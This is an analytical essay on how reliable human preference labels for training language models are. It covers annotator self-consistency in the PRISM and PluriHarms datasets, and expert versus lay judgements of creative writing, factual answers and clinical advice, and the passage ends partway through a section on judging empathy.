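When R is 0.33, as in the example, the reliability of the average rating is 0.50 with two annotators, 0.71 with five and 0.80 with eight, so each additional annotator improves it less.

Published reliability figures can therefore be misleading if they describe an average and the training data contain single labels. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.996 for the combined ratings of nine people who rated model responses. The average correlation between two of them was 0.967, which the formula converts to 0.996 when k = 9. The difference is small here because the individual raters were already highly reliable, but nine raters with an individual reliability of 0.50 would reach 0.90 as a group. OpenAI collected one label for most of InstructGPT's comparisons, so the relevant figure for those data is R, not R_k.

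The formula assumes that extra annotators come from the same population as the first ones, and averaging their labels does not remove views they all share. Fifty lay annotators could produce an almost perfectly reliable average that every counsellor would reject. That average would have poor validity if the developer wanted to know which reply serves the user best.

The interpretation of a reliability value also depends on what the researchers split or averaged. *LLMAdBench* applies the formula to split-half reliability, in which researchers divide the data in two and correlate the results from the two halves. It split the data by source item, so a high value would show that other items would give similar results, but not that other annotators would.

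### Whether annotators agree with themselves

The measures so far concern agreement between people. Self-consistency is how often one person gives the same label to the same item on different occasions, and it limits how much background can explain. A person's profession, religion and age stay the same over a few days, so if their label changes in that time, something else must have caused the change.

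Ghafouri and colleagues connect this to two older ideas from behavioural science. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people who answered the same political question at different times often gave barely related answers. He explained this by arguing that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when asked, based on whatever seems important at that moment. A constructed preference contains some information about what the person cares about, but a change in wording or context can produce a different one.

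Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets to check whether preference labels have the same problem. PRISM contains people's scores for model replies in conversations, and PluriHarms contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful a prompt is. Neither was built to test self-consistency, so the researchers searched for cases where one annotator had scored the same or nearly the same thing more than once. They converted prompts into numerical vectors and kept pairs whose similarity was at least 0.90 in PRISM and 0.70 in PluriHarms, where no annotator rated the same prompt twice. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a single annotator's scores.

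By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures need some care.

In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. Giving different scores to different responses isn't necessarily inconsistent. An appendix reports 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933 (54.9%) at the same 0.90 threshold. The paper does not reconcile this with the 19.9%, and I wouldn't treat either figure as the rate at which people change their minds.

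The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers judged three pairs to be equivalent in meaning and expected the other four to get different ratings, for example because one prompt asked for more graphic cruelty. Going by the definitions in the appendix, annotators rated the worse prompt in those four pairs more than 15 points higher about 106 times, and the 240 includes these sensible answers.

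The three pairs of equivalent prompts are a better test. In 70.8% of 281 observations, an annotator's two ratings differed by at most 15 points. They differed by 16 to 30 points in 12.5% and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One annotator rated a request to override a reactor's safety systems 100 and a differently worded version 0. On average, annotators rated the first wording about 15 points higher, so the change of wording shifted many people's ratings in the same direction. For a pair about reverse-engineering an app, the average ratings were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3), but 22% of annotators gave the two versions ratings more than 30 points apart. That looks more like individual instability. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some annotators may have seen a real difference.

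### The 44 exact repeats

In the 44 strongest cases of inconsistency in PRISM, the same annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to an identical prompt and response from the same model. The average difference was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases into four categories.

| Category | Cases | Interpretation | Example, with one annotator's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (56.8%) | There was no real preference to report | An ordinary reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
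| Constructed preference | 14 (31.8%) | The annotator weighed things differently each time | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9.1%) | The annotator was confused or didn't read carefully | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2.3%) | The annotator had a real view that was not yet firm | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 |

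Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 cases because the scores differed. They don't report how many exact repeats got similar scores, so, as they acknowledge, the table can't show how common non-attitudes are. The 44 inconsistent cases would be half of all exact repeats if there were 88, but only one in twenty if there were 880.

The categories are also the researchers' interpretations of why annotators changed their scores, and nobody asked the annotators for their reasons. The researchers classified all 18 cases with greetings and other routine exchanges as non-attitudes. The paper presents this as support for the categories, but the pattern is partly a result of how the researchers assigned them, which was by considering the type of content and whether a real preference about it seemed plausible. Even with "Hello", the annotator may have scored the greeting by comparison with replies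 they had just seen, or used the scale differently after getting used to it.

The breakdown is more encouraging for subjective outputs. Of the 18 cases that involved matters of opinion, contested values or requests for a piece of writing, the researchers classed 13 as constructed preferences and none as non-attitudes. If they are right, people do care about such responses but weigh the considerations differently each time. Clearer instructions about what to prioritise might reduce that variation, though they wouldn't help someone who has no opinion about a response such as a greeting.

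### Inconsistency, annotator traits and harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether inconsistent annotators have something in common, which would let developers screen them out in advance. They calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator on each theme, such as self-harm or privacy. The ratio is the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme divided by the variance expected from a random set of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the ratings varied as much within the theme as in a random set, and a low ratio means the annotator gave similar ratings to prompts on that theme. Most annotators had ratios below 1.

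Race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures explained almost none of the variation in this ratio among 97 PluriHarms annotators. An analysis of PRISM gave a similar result. Whether such traits predict the harm ratings themselves is a separate question. These results are evidence that careless labeling is not concentrated in one demographic group. However, the analysis did not compare experts with lay annotators, so professional training might still make people more consistent in their own field.

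The ratio is also an odd measure of consistency because it compares ratings of different prompts. Suppose a strict annotator rates every prompt about violence between 95 and 100, and harmless prompts on other themes about 10. This annotator's ratio for violence is close to zero. A more permissive annotator who rates prompts about violence from 20 for mild to 90 for extreme gets a much higher ratio and may have made finer distinctions.

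Some of the paper's correlation between consistency and harm ratings may come from the scale itself. Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgements more permissive. But under the 15-point rule, someone who only uses scores from 90 to 100 can never be inconsistent, even if they score at random. The ratio partly corrects for this by dividing by the annotator's own spread, but a strict annotator who rates every harmful prompt at the top of the scale still gets a low ratio.

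Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The paper doesn't show how these counts lead to 18.6%, or how many labels a random half would flip, though it would also flip some close decisions.

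The result shows that a cleaning step that sounds neutral can change the content of the labels. Filtering makes the labels stricter, much as OpenAI's screening could have removed people with a different view of sensitive speech. Even if the 18.6% is right, it doesn't show that the filtered labels are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

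### A planned retest

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a more direct but small test. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, where one response drew on personal information about them and the other did not. They could rate either response as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants rated some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier ratings.

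They favoured the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) where the original preference was strong and 58.6% (17 of 29) where it was slight. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few cases it could easily be due to chance. The overall figure has a margin of error of at least ten percentage points either way. Based on these results, the researchers used only the strong preferences to train and test their reward model.

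Unlike the PRISM cases, these pairs were not selected because participants' judgments had changed. Participants were also judging responses to their own questions, and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences, so these participants should be more likely than most to have settled preferences. However, any judgment that moved to "about the same" counted as a change, so not all of the other 24 were reversals.

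Random reporting errors large enough to produce a 68% match rate would also shrink the measured differences between annotators of different backgrounds. Suppose each annotator has a settled preference but reports the opposite one time in five. Two reports of the same preference match if both are correct (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), for a total of 68%. If every counsellor preferred the prudent reply and every lay annotator preferred the warm one, 80% of counsellors and 20% of lay annotators would choose the prudent reply, so a true gap of 100 points would be measured as 60. A true gap of 30 points would be measured as 18. Recruiting more annotators would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the 12-point shortfall. Even someone who knew every annotator's true preference could predict only 80% of the labels.

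Annotators can reverse a choice without making an error. A person who slightly prefers one response might choose it 75% of the time, so their two answers would match only 62.5% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such weak preferences can be defensible. An annotator may also consistently find both responses acceptable and switch between them only because the task requires picking one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates this effect of forced choice from rater error. Letting annotators declare a tie, or mark every acceptable response, would remove some of this apparent inconsistency.

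Developers can measure annotators' self-consistency fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to detect someone who clicks at random but not to rank ordinary annotators. If an annotator's true consistency rate is 70%, an estimate from 20 repeats would often be off by ten percentage points.

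Annotators who are consistent with themselves don't necessarily agree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Every repeat rating was within one point of the original, but the correlation between different annotators was 0.47 for overall similarity and 0.45 for similarity of meaning. Within one point is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, and the annotators were rating similarity, not preference. Still, high self-consistency with low agreement between annotators is the pattern to look for if background matters.

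## Expert and lay judgements of creative writing

If expertise affects preference labels anywhere, it should affect them in creative writing, because people spend years learning to write and judge stories. Most studies ask experts and lay readers to judge human-written and machine-written texts without telling them which is which. The results show how strongly each group favours the human text, which is an imperfect measure of how well the group judges, because the machine-written text can be better.

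### English teachers and crowdworkers

Karpinska and colleagues (2021) had English teachers and Mechanical Turk workers rate stories written by people and by a language model. When the workers rated the two kinds of story separately, they showed no preference for the human ones. The teachers clearly preferred the human stories even when rating the two kinds separately, according to the summary in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023).

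That paper followed the same procedure with its own teachers, who rated 200 stories by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and then 200 by people. Three other teachers rated both kinds in random order. Teachers very clearly favoured the human stories on every quality except grammar, so they were responding to more than surface errors.

Rating stories in separate batches is hard because readers have to remember a standard from one batch to the next. A teacher who has marked hundreds of pupils' stories has such a standard, but a crowdworker may not, and may give middling scores to every story. *The Next Chapter* (2023) cites Karpinska and colleagues for the finding that ratings from Mechanical Turk can be highly variable and poorly calibrated. Its own workers also disagreed widely; they had passed a test of reading English stories but received only two worked examples. Annotators who choose between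 two stories side by side have less need to remember a standard, so the 2021 result is only weak evidence that crowdworkers would make such choices badly.

### Fourteen tests of a story

The result was one reason Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) hired only experts for *Art or Artifice?*. Another was an estimate that 33–46% of crowdworkers were using language models to do their tasks, so a label attributed to a person might have come from a model.

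Eight people with training or professional experience in creative writing proposed ways to judge a short story, and the researchers turned these into 14 yes-or-no tests. Ten other experts then applied the tests: four university teachers of creative writing, two literary agents, and four writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest degree in the field in the United States.

The experts read 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Each model wrote from a one-sentence summary of a *New Yorker* plot, and the researchers had it expand its draft to within 200 words of the original's length. Three experts judged each group of four stories, giving 2,016 verdicts, each with a written reason. The table shows the share of "yes" verdicts on four of the tests and the agreement between experts, measured by Fleiss' kappa.

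| Test | New Yorker | Claude 1.3 | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 91.7% | 55.6% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 0.27 |
| Character development | 61.1% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 0.31 |
| Original theme and content | 75.0% | 11.1% | 19.4% | 0% | 0.66 |
| Meaning below the surface | 88.9% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 2.8% | 0.66 |
| Average of all 14 | 84.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 8.7% | 0.41 |

Experts also ranked the *New Yorker* story first in 89% of assessments, and their counts of how many tests each story passed correlated at 0.69. Some of that agreement comes from the choice of stories. The set mixed professional fiction with the output of 2023 models, so the differences in quality were very large, and experts who agreed only that the *New Yorker* stories were better would still have produced a high correlation. The figures don't measure how well experts would agree on two competent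 stories.

The study also cannot show that experts judge better than other readers, because it included no lay readers and adopted a principle from creativity research that experts in a field are collectively the best judges of creative work. Experts also wrote the tests.

The written comments reveal more about what experts respond to. Some describe faults that any reader could check against the text, such as characters who disappear or actions that contradict earlier ones. One expert noticed that "inky sky" appeared in many of the stories. Other complaints are about dialogue in which characters state exactly what they feel, leaving nothing for the reader to infer. This is a fault by the standards of literary fiction, but many readers enjoy dialogue like this.

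### The same excerpts before two kinds of reader

To separate these possibilities, researchers need experts and lay readers to judge the same texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did this in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, a preregistered study (they published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance). The figures below are from the paper's fourth version, which has a larger sample of lay readers than earlier versions.

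The researchers chose 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Junot Díaz. For each author, three writers from leading American MFA programmes each wrote an excerpt of up to 450 words in the author's style. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages, a description of the style and an outline of the content. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one machine excerpt.

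In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using the author's complete works except the passage that the writers had been asked to emulate. Each tuned model wrote one excerpt, which the researchers paired with each of the three human excerpts for that author, giving 90 pairs.

The readers were 28 people from the MFA programmes and 516 college-educated general readers recruited through the research platform Prolific. Three MFA readers and 19 to 21 general readers judged each pair of excerpts and explained their choices. To judge quality, they chose the better-written excerpt. To judge style, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its voice.

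### Reading the odds ratios

The study reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 75% chance corresponds to odds of 3. The odds ratio here is the odds that a reader picks the machine excerpt divided by the odds that the reader picks the human one. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human excerpts.

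These ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they are, because each one divides the odds of choosing one excerpt by the odds of choosing the other, and the two odds are reciprocals. If readers pick the machine excerpt 74% of the time, its odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85, and the human excerpt's odds are 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35. The ratio between them is about 8.1, the square of 2.85. The table therefore also gives the share of choices that went to the machine excerpt. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon report the shares for the fine-tuned model, and the approximate shares for the prompted models are calculated from the ratios.

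| Comparison with human writers | MFA readers: odds ratio | MFA readers: share choosing AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, style | 0.16 | about 29% | 1.06 | about 51% |
| Prompted models, quality | 0.13 | about 27% | 1.82 | about 57% |
| Fine-tuned model, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

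For prompted models, a developer would draw opposite conclusions about quality from the two groups' choices. MFA readers preferred the human excerpt nearly three times out of four, while general readers tended to prefer the machine excerpt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average machine excerpt would score about 0.3 points above the human one based on general readers' choices, and about 1.0 points below it based on MFA readers' choices.

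After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the machine-written text, though the MFA readers' preference on quality was modest (95% confidence interval about 52% to 63% of choices). The gap between the groups narrowed from about 31 to 12 percentage points on quality and from about 22 to 6 on style. The remaining interaction between type of reader and type of writer was statistically significant for both quality (p < 0.0001) and style (p = 0.021).

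Fine-tuning may not account for all of that fall, because the tuned comparison covered 30 authors instead of 50 and one model instead of three. The researchers also used GPT-4o to correct grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the final tuned excerpts, while at least one human excerpt still had a misspelling when readers saw it.

Newer models have since replaced all of these, and the gaps may be different for them. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the machine-written passages. Those readers chose to take part, so the sample, though large, is not representative.

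### Who the expert judges were

The 28 MFA readers also wrote the human excerpts. None of them judged their own work, but they were judging their peers' attempts at the same task. People from the same programmes are likely to share ideas about good prose, which could have inflated their preference for the human excerpts over those from the prompted models. Their preference for the fine-tuned model is harder to dismiss for the same reason, because they chose it over their peers' writing.

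Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon justify using the same people as writers and judges by arguing that a good writer is also likely to be a good reader. Anthropic's researchers made a similar assumption in 2022 when they selected workers by the quality of their conversations, but their own data gave some reason to doubt it.

The groups also earned different pay. MFA readers received $7.50 for each quality comparison and $10 for each style comparison, while general readers received about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write their reasons, but the MFA readers may still have taken more care, which could explain some of the difference between the groups.

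MFA readers agreed with one another far more than general readers did. Kappa for the quality of prompted excerpts was 0.41 among MFA readers and 0.08 among general readers. With the fine-tuned model, it was 0.67 and 0.12, respectively. A kappa of 0.67 means that two MFA readers picked the same excerpt about 84% of the time. As a group, they were fairly evenly divided between human and machine writing, so they were agreeing about which particular excerpts were better rather than consistently favouring one kind of author.

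The general readers may have agreed so little because their tastes differed, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon conclude, or because many of them had no firm preference and picked almost at random. Distinguishing these explanations would require repeat judgements from the same readers.

In either case, averaging the labels of more readers can compensate for disagreement among them. If kappa stands in for the reliability of a single label, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.62 for the average of 19 general readers and 0.68 for the average of three MFA readers. The larger panel is nearly as reliable, but its average reflects a different preference.

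### How much clichés explain

The researchers also asked why MFA readers disliked the prompted excerpts. They ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It flagged 97% of prompted excerpts and 3% of fine-tuned ones. In the prompted condition, the odds that an MFA reader would choose an excerpt for its style were about one-sixth as high at the highest detector score as at the lowest. General readers showed no such aversion.

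Pangram gave nearly all human excerpts a score close to 0 and nearly all prompted excerpts a score close to 1. The finding that MFA readers avoided high-scoring excerpts therefore largely repeats the finding that they avoided machine-written ones, and it explains their preferences less than it seems to.

Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés in each excerpt, and two of the researchers independently reviewed the list. They counted only the phrases they both judged to be clichés. Cliché density is the percentage of an excerpt's words that fall within those phrases.

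A mediation analysis then estimated how much clichés contributed to the link between detector score and preference. If machine-like excerpts contain more clichés and readers dislike clichés, the link should weaken once the analysis controls for cliché density. For MFA readers and prompted models, cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link. With the fine-tuned model, it accounted for 1.3%, which was not distinguishable from zero. Three stylistic features together, including cliché density, accounted for 25.4% in the prompted condition.

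According to the paper's abstract, the reversal occurs because fine-tuning removes stylistic quirks such as clichés. The percentages support a weaker claim, since all three features together leave about three-quarters of the link unexplained. The researchers also did not test whether adding clichés to an excerpt or removing them changed readers' choices. They did not run the mediation analysis for general readers, who had no aversion for it to explain.

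### Modelling each reader's taste

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, studied this disagreement by modelling what each reader seems to value. They combined five existing datasets, totalling 1,471 texts and 101 readers, including the stories and judgements from *Art or Artifice?*.

| Dataset | Texts | Readers | How often readers favoured AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLM | Film synopses of about 80 words | 68 business students | 57.6% |
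| HANNA | Stories from short prompts | 10 Mechanical Turk workers | Not given in the main comparison |
| Confederacy | Comic stories from a single prompt | 10 creative writing students | 23.0% |
| Pron vs Prompt | Synopses by GPT-4 and the novelist Patricio Pron | 6 critics, scholars and editors | 13.1% |
| *Art or Artifice?* | Short stories | 7 critics and writers | 2.2% |

The method has several steps:

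1. A program measures 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, vocabulary, readability, the spread of topics, changes in emotional tone and how predictable the words are to a language model.
2. The researchers add up each reader's scores for a text and convert the totals into pairs, each with a winner and a loser.
3. For every reader, they train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the winner from the differences in features.
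4. They record how much each feature contributes to the predictions, which gives every reader a profile of 17 weights.
5. A clustering algorithm sorts the profiles into two groups without any information about the readers' backgrounds.

One group was mainly lay readers, whose profiles gave most weight to sentence length, grammatical complexity, vocabulary and readability. The other was mainly experts, whose profiles emphasised variety of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and emotional tone. Predictability had similar weight in both groups.

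The weights show that a feature matters to a reader but not whether the reader wants more or less of it, so Marco and colleagues inferred this from the texts each group preferred. Experts tended to favour texts with a less cheerful tone, more emotional variation and less similarity between neighbouring sentences.

The clusters broadly matched expertise. Most of the business students and Mechanical Turk workers fell into the first cluster, most of the critics and professional writers fell into the second, and the creative writing students were divided between the two. Marco and colleagues describe this as a strong correlation and plot the split, but give no percentage.

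A more serious problem with the comparison is that experts and lay readers never judged the same stories, because each dataset had its own texts and only one kind of reader. GPT-4's synopses were much more cheerful than Pron's, with average sentiment scores of 0.78 and 0.05, so emotional tone would look important in the profile of anyone who preferred Pron, whatever their reason. A business student reading those synopses might have got the same profile as the critics. Marco and colleagues argue that the pattern is robust because it appears across such different datasets, but the differences between datasets are confounded with expertise and could also have produced the pattern.

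Lay readers did not favour machine writing in every dataset, and preferences depended on the model and the task as well as on the reader. In HANNA, the Mechanical Turk workers rated human stories above the output of all ten systems on every criterion, but those systems were from GPT-2's generation or earlier. By contrast, the creative writing students gave GPT-4 the highest average scores of any human or machine author for stories about a comic battle between Ignatius J. Reilly and a pterodactyl.

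### Perception or taste

Experts may prefer different texts from lay readers because they notice defects that lay readers miss. A lay reader who overlooks a worn-out simile might agree that it spoils the paragraph once someone points it out, in which case the expert's label corrects an error. Or both readers may notice the simile and only one of them may mind it, so that the expert's label records another preference.

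Experts may agree closely because they notice more flaws, or because their writing programmes taught them to dislike the same things. Either could explain one published example, in which two of the three MFA readers independently criticised a machine excerpt for comparing passing weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle.

The style question comes closest to testing perception. Readers judged which excerpt sounded more like an original passage they were shown, so their own taste in prose should have mattered less. MFA readers clearly favoured the human excerpts over those from prompted models. General readers split almost evenly, with a kappa of only 0.10, as one would expect if many of them could not tell the difference. They did respond to some differences in style, however, since they chose the fine-tuned excerpts 80% of the time.

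Missed defects can't fully explain general readers' judgements of quality. Readers who don't notice clichés should be indifferent between an excerpt with many and one with few. But general readers leaned towards the prompted machine excerpts, so something in those excerpts must have appealed to them. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon suggest that general readers may attend more to grammar, clarity and flow. These are reasonable criteria, and giving them more weight is a difference of taste.

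Experts may also have recognised machine writing and marked it down for that reason. In *Art or Artifice?*, they attributed more than 80% of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stories to AI. Readers in the SLM study gave lower ratings when they knew that AI had written a text. The fine-tuning result fits this explanation too, because a penalty for machine authorship would disappear once the text no longer sounded like a machine. (Training evaluators to recognise machine text could therefore change their preferences as well as their accuracy.)

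A direct test would be to have lay readers choose, show them the clichés and contradictions that experts had marked, and ask them to choose again. If most changed their minds, the experts had seen something the lay readers missed. If they agreed that the phrases were familiar but still liked the excerpt, the difference was one of taste. None of these studies ran such a test. An easier first check would be to read the reasons that general readers wrote for their choices, which could show whether they overlooked or praised the lines that MFA readers criticised.

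For now, the evidence favours a mixture, with perception mattering more for style and taste more for quality.

### Which readers for which purpose

A developer whose chatbot writes bedtime stories for families wants to know what parents and children enjoy. Labels from general readers are the right evidence for that, even if a novelist would dislike the stories they prefer. Because one general reader's choice is a poor predictor of another's, the developer needs many readers for each pair of stories, or many pairs.

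A tool that helps novelists revise a manuscript needs labels from people who can spot what an editor would reject. Expert labels are also needed for imitating a particular author, because experts seem to notice differences that others don't. But the experts must know the relevant kind of writing. MFA programmes mostly teach literary fiction, so their graduates may be poor judges of a thriller or a romance.

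Developers may not need preference labels to identify contradictions, characters who disappear from the story, or repeated phrases. They can ask annotators or a program to find these faults, then check the text to confirm them.

Pooling everyone's votes is a poor way to use the two groups because it hides the experts' strong preference for the human writers. If the three MFA readers and 19 general readers had equal votes on the quality of the prompted excerpts, the machine's writing would get about 53% of the votes. A developer who had paid $7.50 for each expert judgement would gain almost nothing from it.

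## Expert and lay judgements of advice, factual answers and emotional support

Experts may judge stories differently partly because they notice faults that other readers miss. Missed faults matter more in advice and factual answers, because users may act on what they read.

Any careful reader can tell whether a response is fluent, long, confident or warm. Recognising a factual error, a missing warning, or kind words that encourage a harmful belief takes knowledge, or at least some checking. Lay annotators can therefore favour a response for its style without noticing its faults.

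Suppose a user has lost their job and asks whether they can challenge the dismissal. Response A is short and cautious, and mentions that the deadline for a claim is a few weeks away. Response B is longer, more sympathetic and more confident, but leaves out the deadline. Suppose also that 90% of annotators who notice the omission choose A, while 60% of those who don't notice it choose B. If 80% of employment lawyers notice, A gets 80% of their choices. If 20% of lay annotators notice, A gets only 50% of theirs, and a reward model fitted to their labels for this pair would score the two responses equally. If only 10% of lay annotators notice, B gets 55% of their choices.

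The problem gets worse over a whole dataset, because almost every annotator responds to warmth and confidence, while only a few respond to a deadline missing from the answer. The labels therefore give the reward model a much stronger signal about manner than about substance.

Omissions are especially hard to catch because nothing in the text points to them, whereas an annotator can look up a false statement. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching wrote criteria for a good response after reading the prompt but before seeing any response, and they drew on knowledge that the prompt did not contain. Someone with such criteria in mind can notice what a response leaves out.

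### Errors that anyone could have checked

Two studies from 2023 show how often crowdworkers miss factual errors that take no special training to spot. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. They varied the length (about 50 or 100 words), the number and seriousness of factual errors, and the quality of the English. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga, for stress.

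On Mechanical Turk, 377 American workers compared pairs of answers, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, a rescaled form of the Bradley–Terry model in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. When workers judged accuracy alone, short answers with several major errors scored 955 and correct short answers scored 963, so the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. The choices of a second group of 20 people produced ratings of 787 and 1,040 for the same two kinds of answer, so the correct one would win about 81% of the time.

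On overall quality, the crowdworkers scored long answers with major errors above correct short ones (1,025 to 970), while the second group scored the correct short answers higher (1,029 to 892).

Wu and Aji call the second group experts, but its members qualified by holding a master's degree from an English-speaking country, and the researchers left out questions that needed specialist knowledge. The difference between the groups is more likely to come from care than expertise, because the graduates spent about two minutes on each comparison, while the crowdworkers only had to wait 20 seconds before submitting. The graduates' scores are imprecise because they judged only 200 pairs, or about 33 for each kind of answer. The crowdworkers weren't choosing entirely at random, since between two long answers they favoured the correct one over the one with major errors about 59% of the time.

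In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave several language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, assertively or in other styles. Crowdworkers from Prolific then marked the errors in each response and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 responses themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

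| Style of response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones. A developer relying on the crowdworkers' marks would conclude that assertive responses were the most accurate of the three styles, although the researchers found the most errors in them. The researchers checked only about 60 responses per style, so the difference between their error rates of 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance, but the gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive responses is too large to be. However, the researchers knew their own hypothesis when they marked errors, and they acknowledge that their annotations are not strictly unbiased.

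Pay may explain part of the gap, as it may in the creative-writing studies. Workers earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, so those who looked up every claim earned less per hour than those who skimmed. But workers' impressions of a response also affected what they marked. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response to a different prompt. Workers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though the mismatched prompt didn't make their facts any less accurate.

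A separate group of workers rated the overall quality of responses from 1 to 5. Their ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Better responses may also sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that a confident tone earned higher ratings. In an earlier part of the study, which did not vary the style, factual errors lowered the quality score much less than refusals, which anyone can recognise.

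Both studies used models that are now long out of date. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, the mistakes that remain probably take more knowledge to spot, and telling annotators to be more careful will help less.

### Dietitians and psychologists

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) studied questions that annotators need training to judge. They recruited ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, with an average of about 10 and 15 years of experience respectively. Each specialist compared 25 pairs of responses in their own field, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5, and explained every choice. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

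Specialists agreed with one another on the better response 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. The model judge agreed with them 64% and 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Telling the model judge to act as an expert raised its agreement to 68% and 64%, but with only 25 questions in each field, a four-point improvement could come from a single question.

Szymanski and colleagues suspected that the judge had learned lay preferences from its training, because developers mostly use lay annotators for RLHF. They gave the same comparisons to ten lay people per field. The lay annotators agreed significantly more with the judge in its ordinary form than when it was acting as an expert, while specialists showed the reverse pattern. This result fits their suspicion but doesn't show that lay feedback in training was the cause. It is also only indirect evidence of how lay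 people and specialists differ, because it compares each group with a model.

The specialists' written reasons are more informative. One dietitian rejected a claim about carbohydrates as misleading, and another objected that a response did not warn a person with diabetes about the ketogenic diet. A psychologist called one response harmful because it used a few vague symptoms to tell the user what condition they probably had. A lay reader could easily find the same response direct and useful. The model judge's explanations often omitted such problems and listed following the prompt or giving detail as strengths.

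Specialists often preferred the shorter response because a client could absorb it, and one psychologist worried that a long list of symptoms would alarm a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Anyone can see how long and clear a response is, but clinicians are trained to judge how much information a particular reader can use. A developer who asked specialists only to check facts would miss this judgement.

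### Judging empathy

Emotional support has fewer facts to check, so it is less obvious what an expert could see that a lay reader could not. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared experts, crowdworkers and language models on 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets:

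- Empathetic Dialogues, in which Mechanical Turk workers talked about situations that had made them feel a given emotion.
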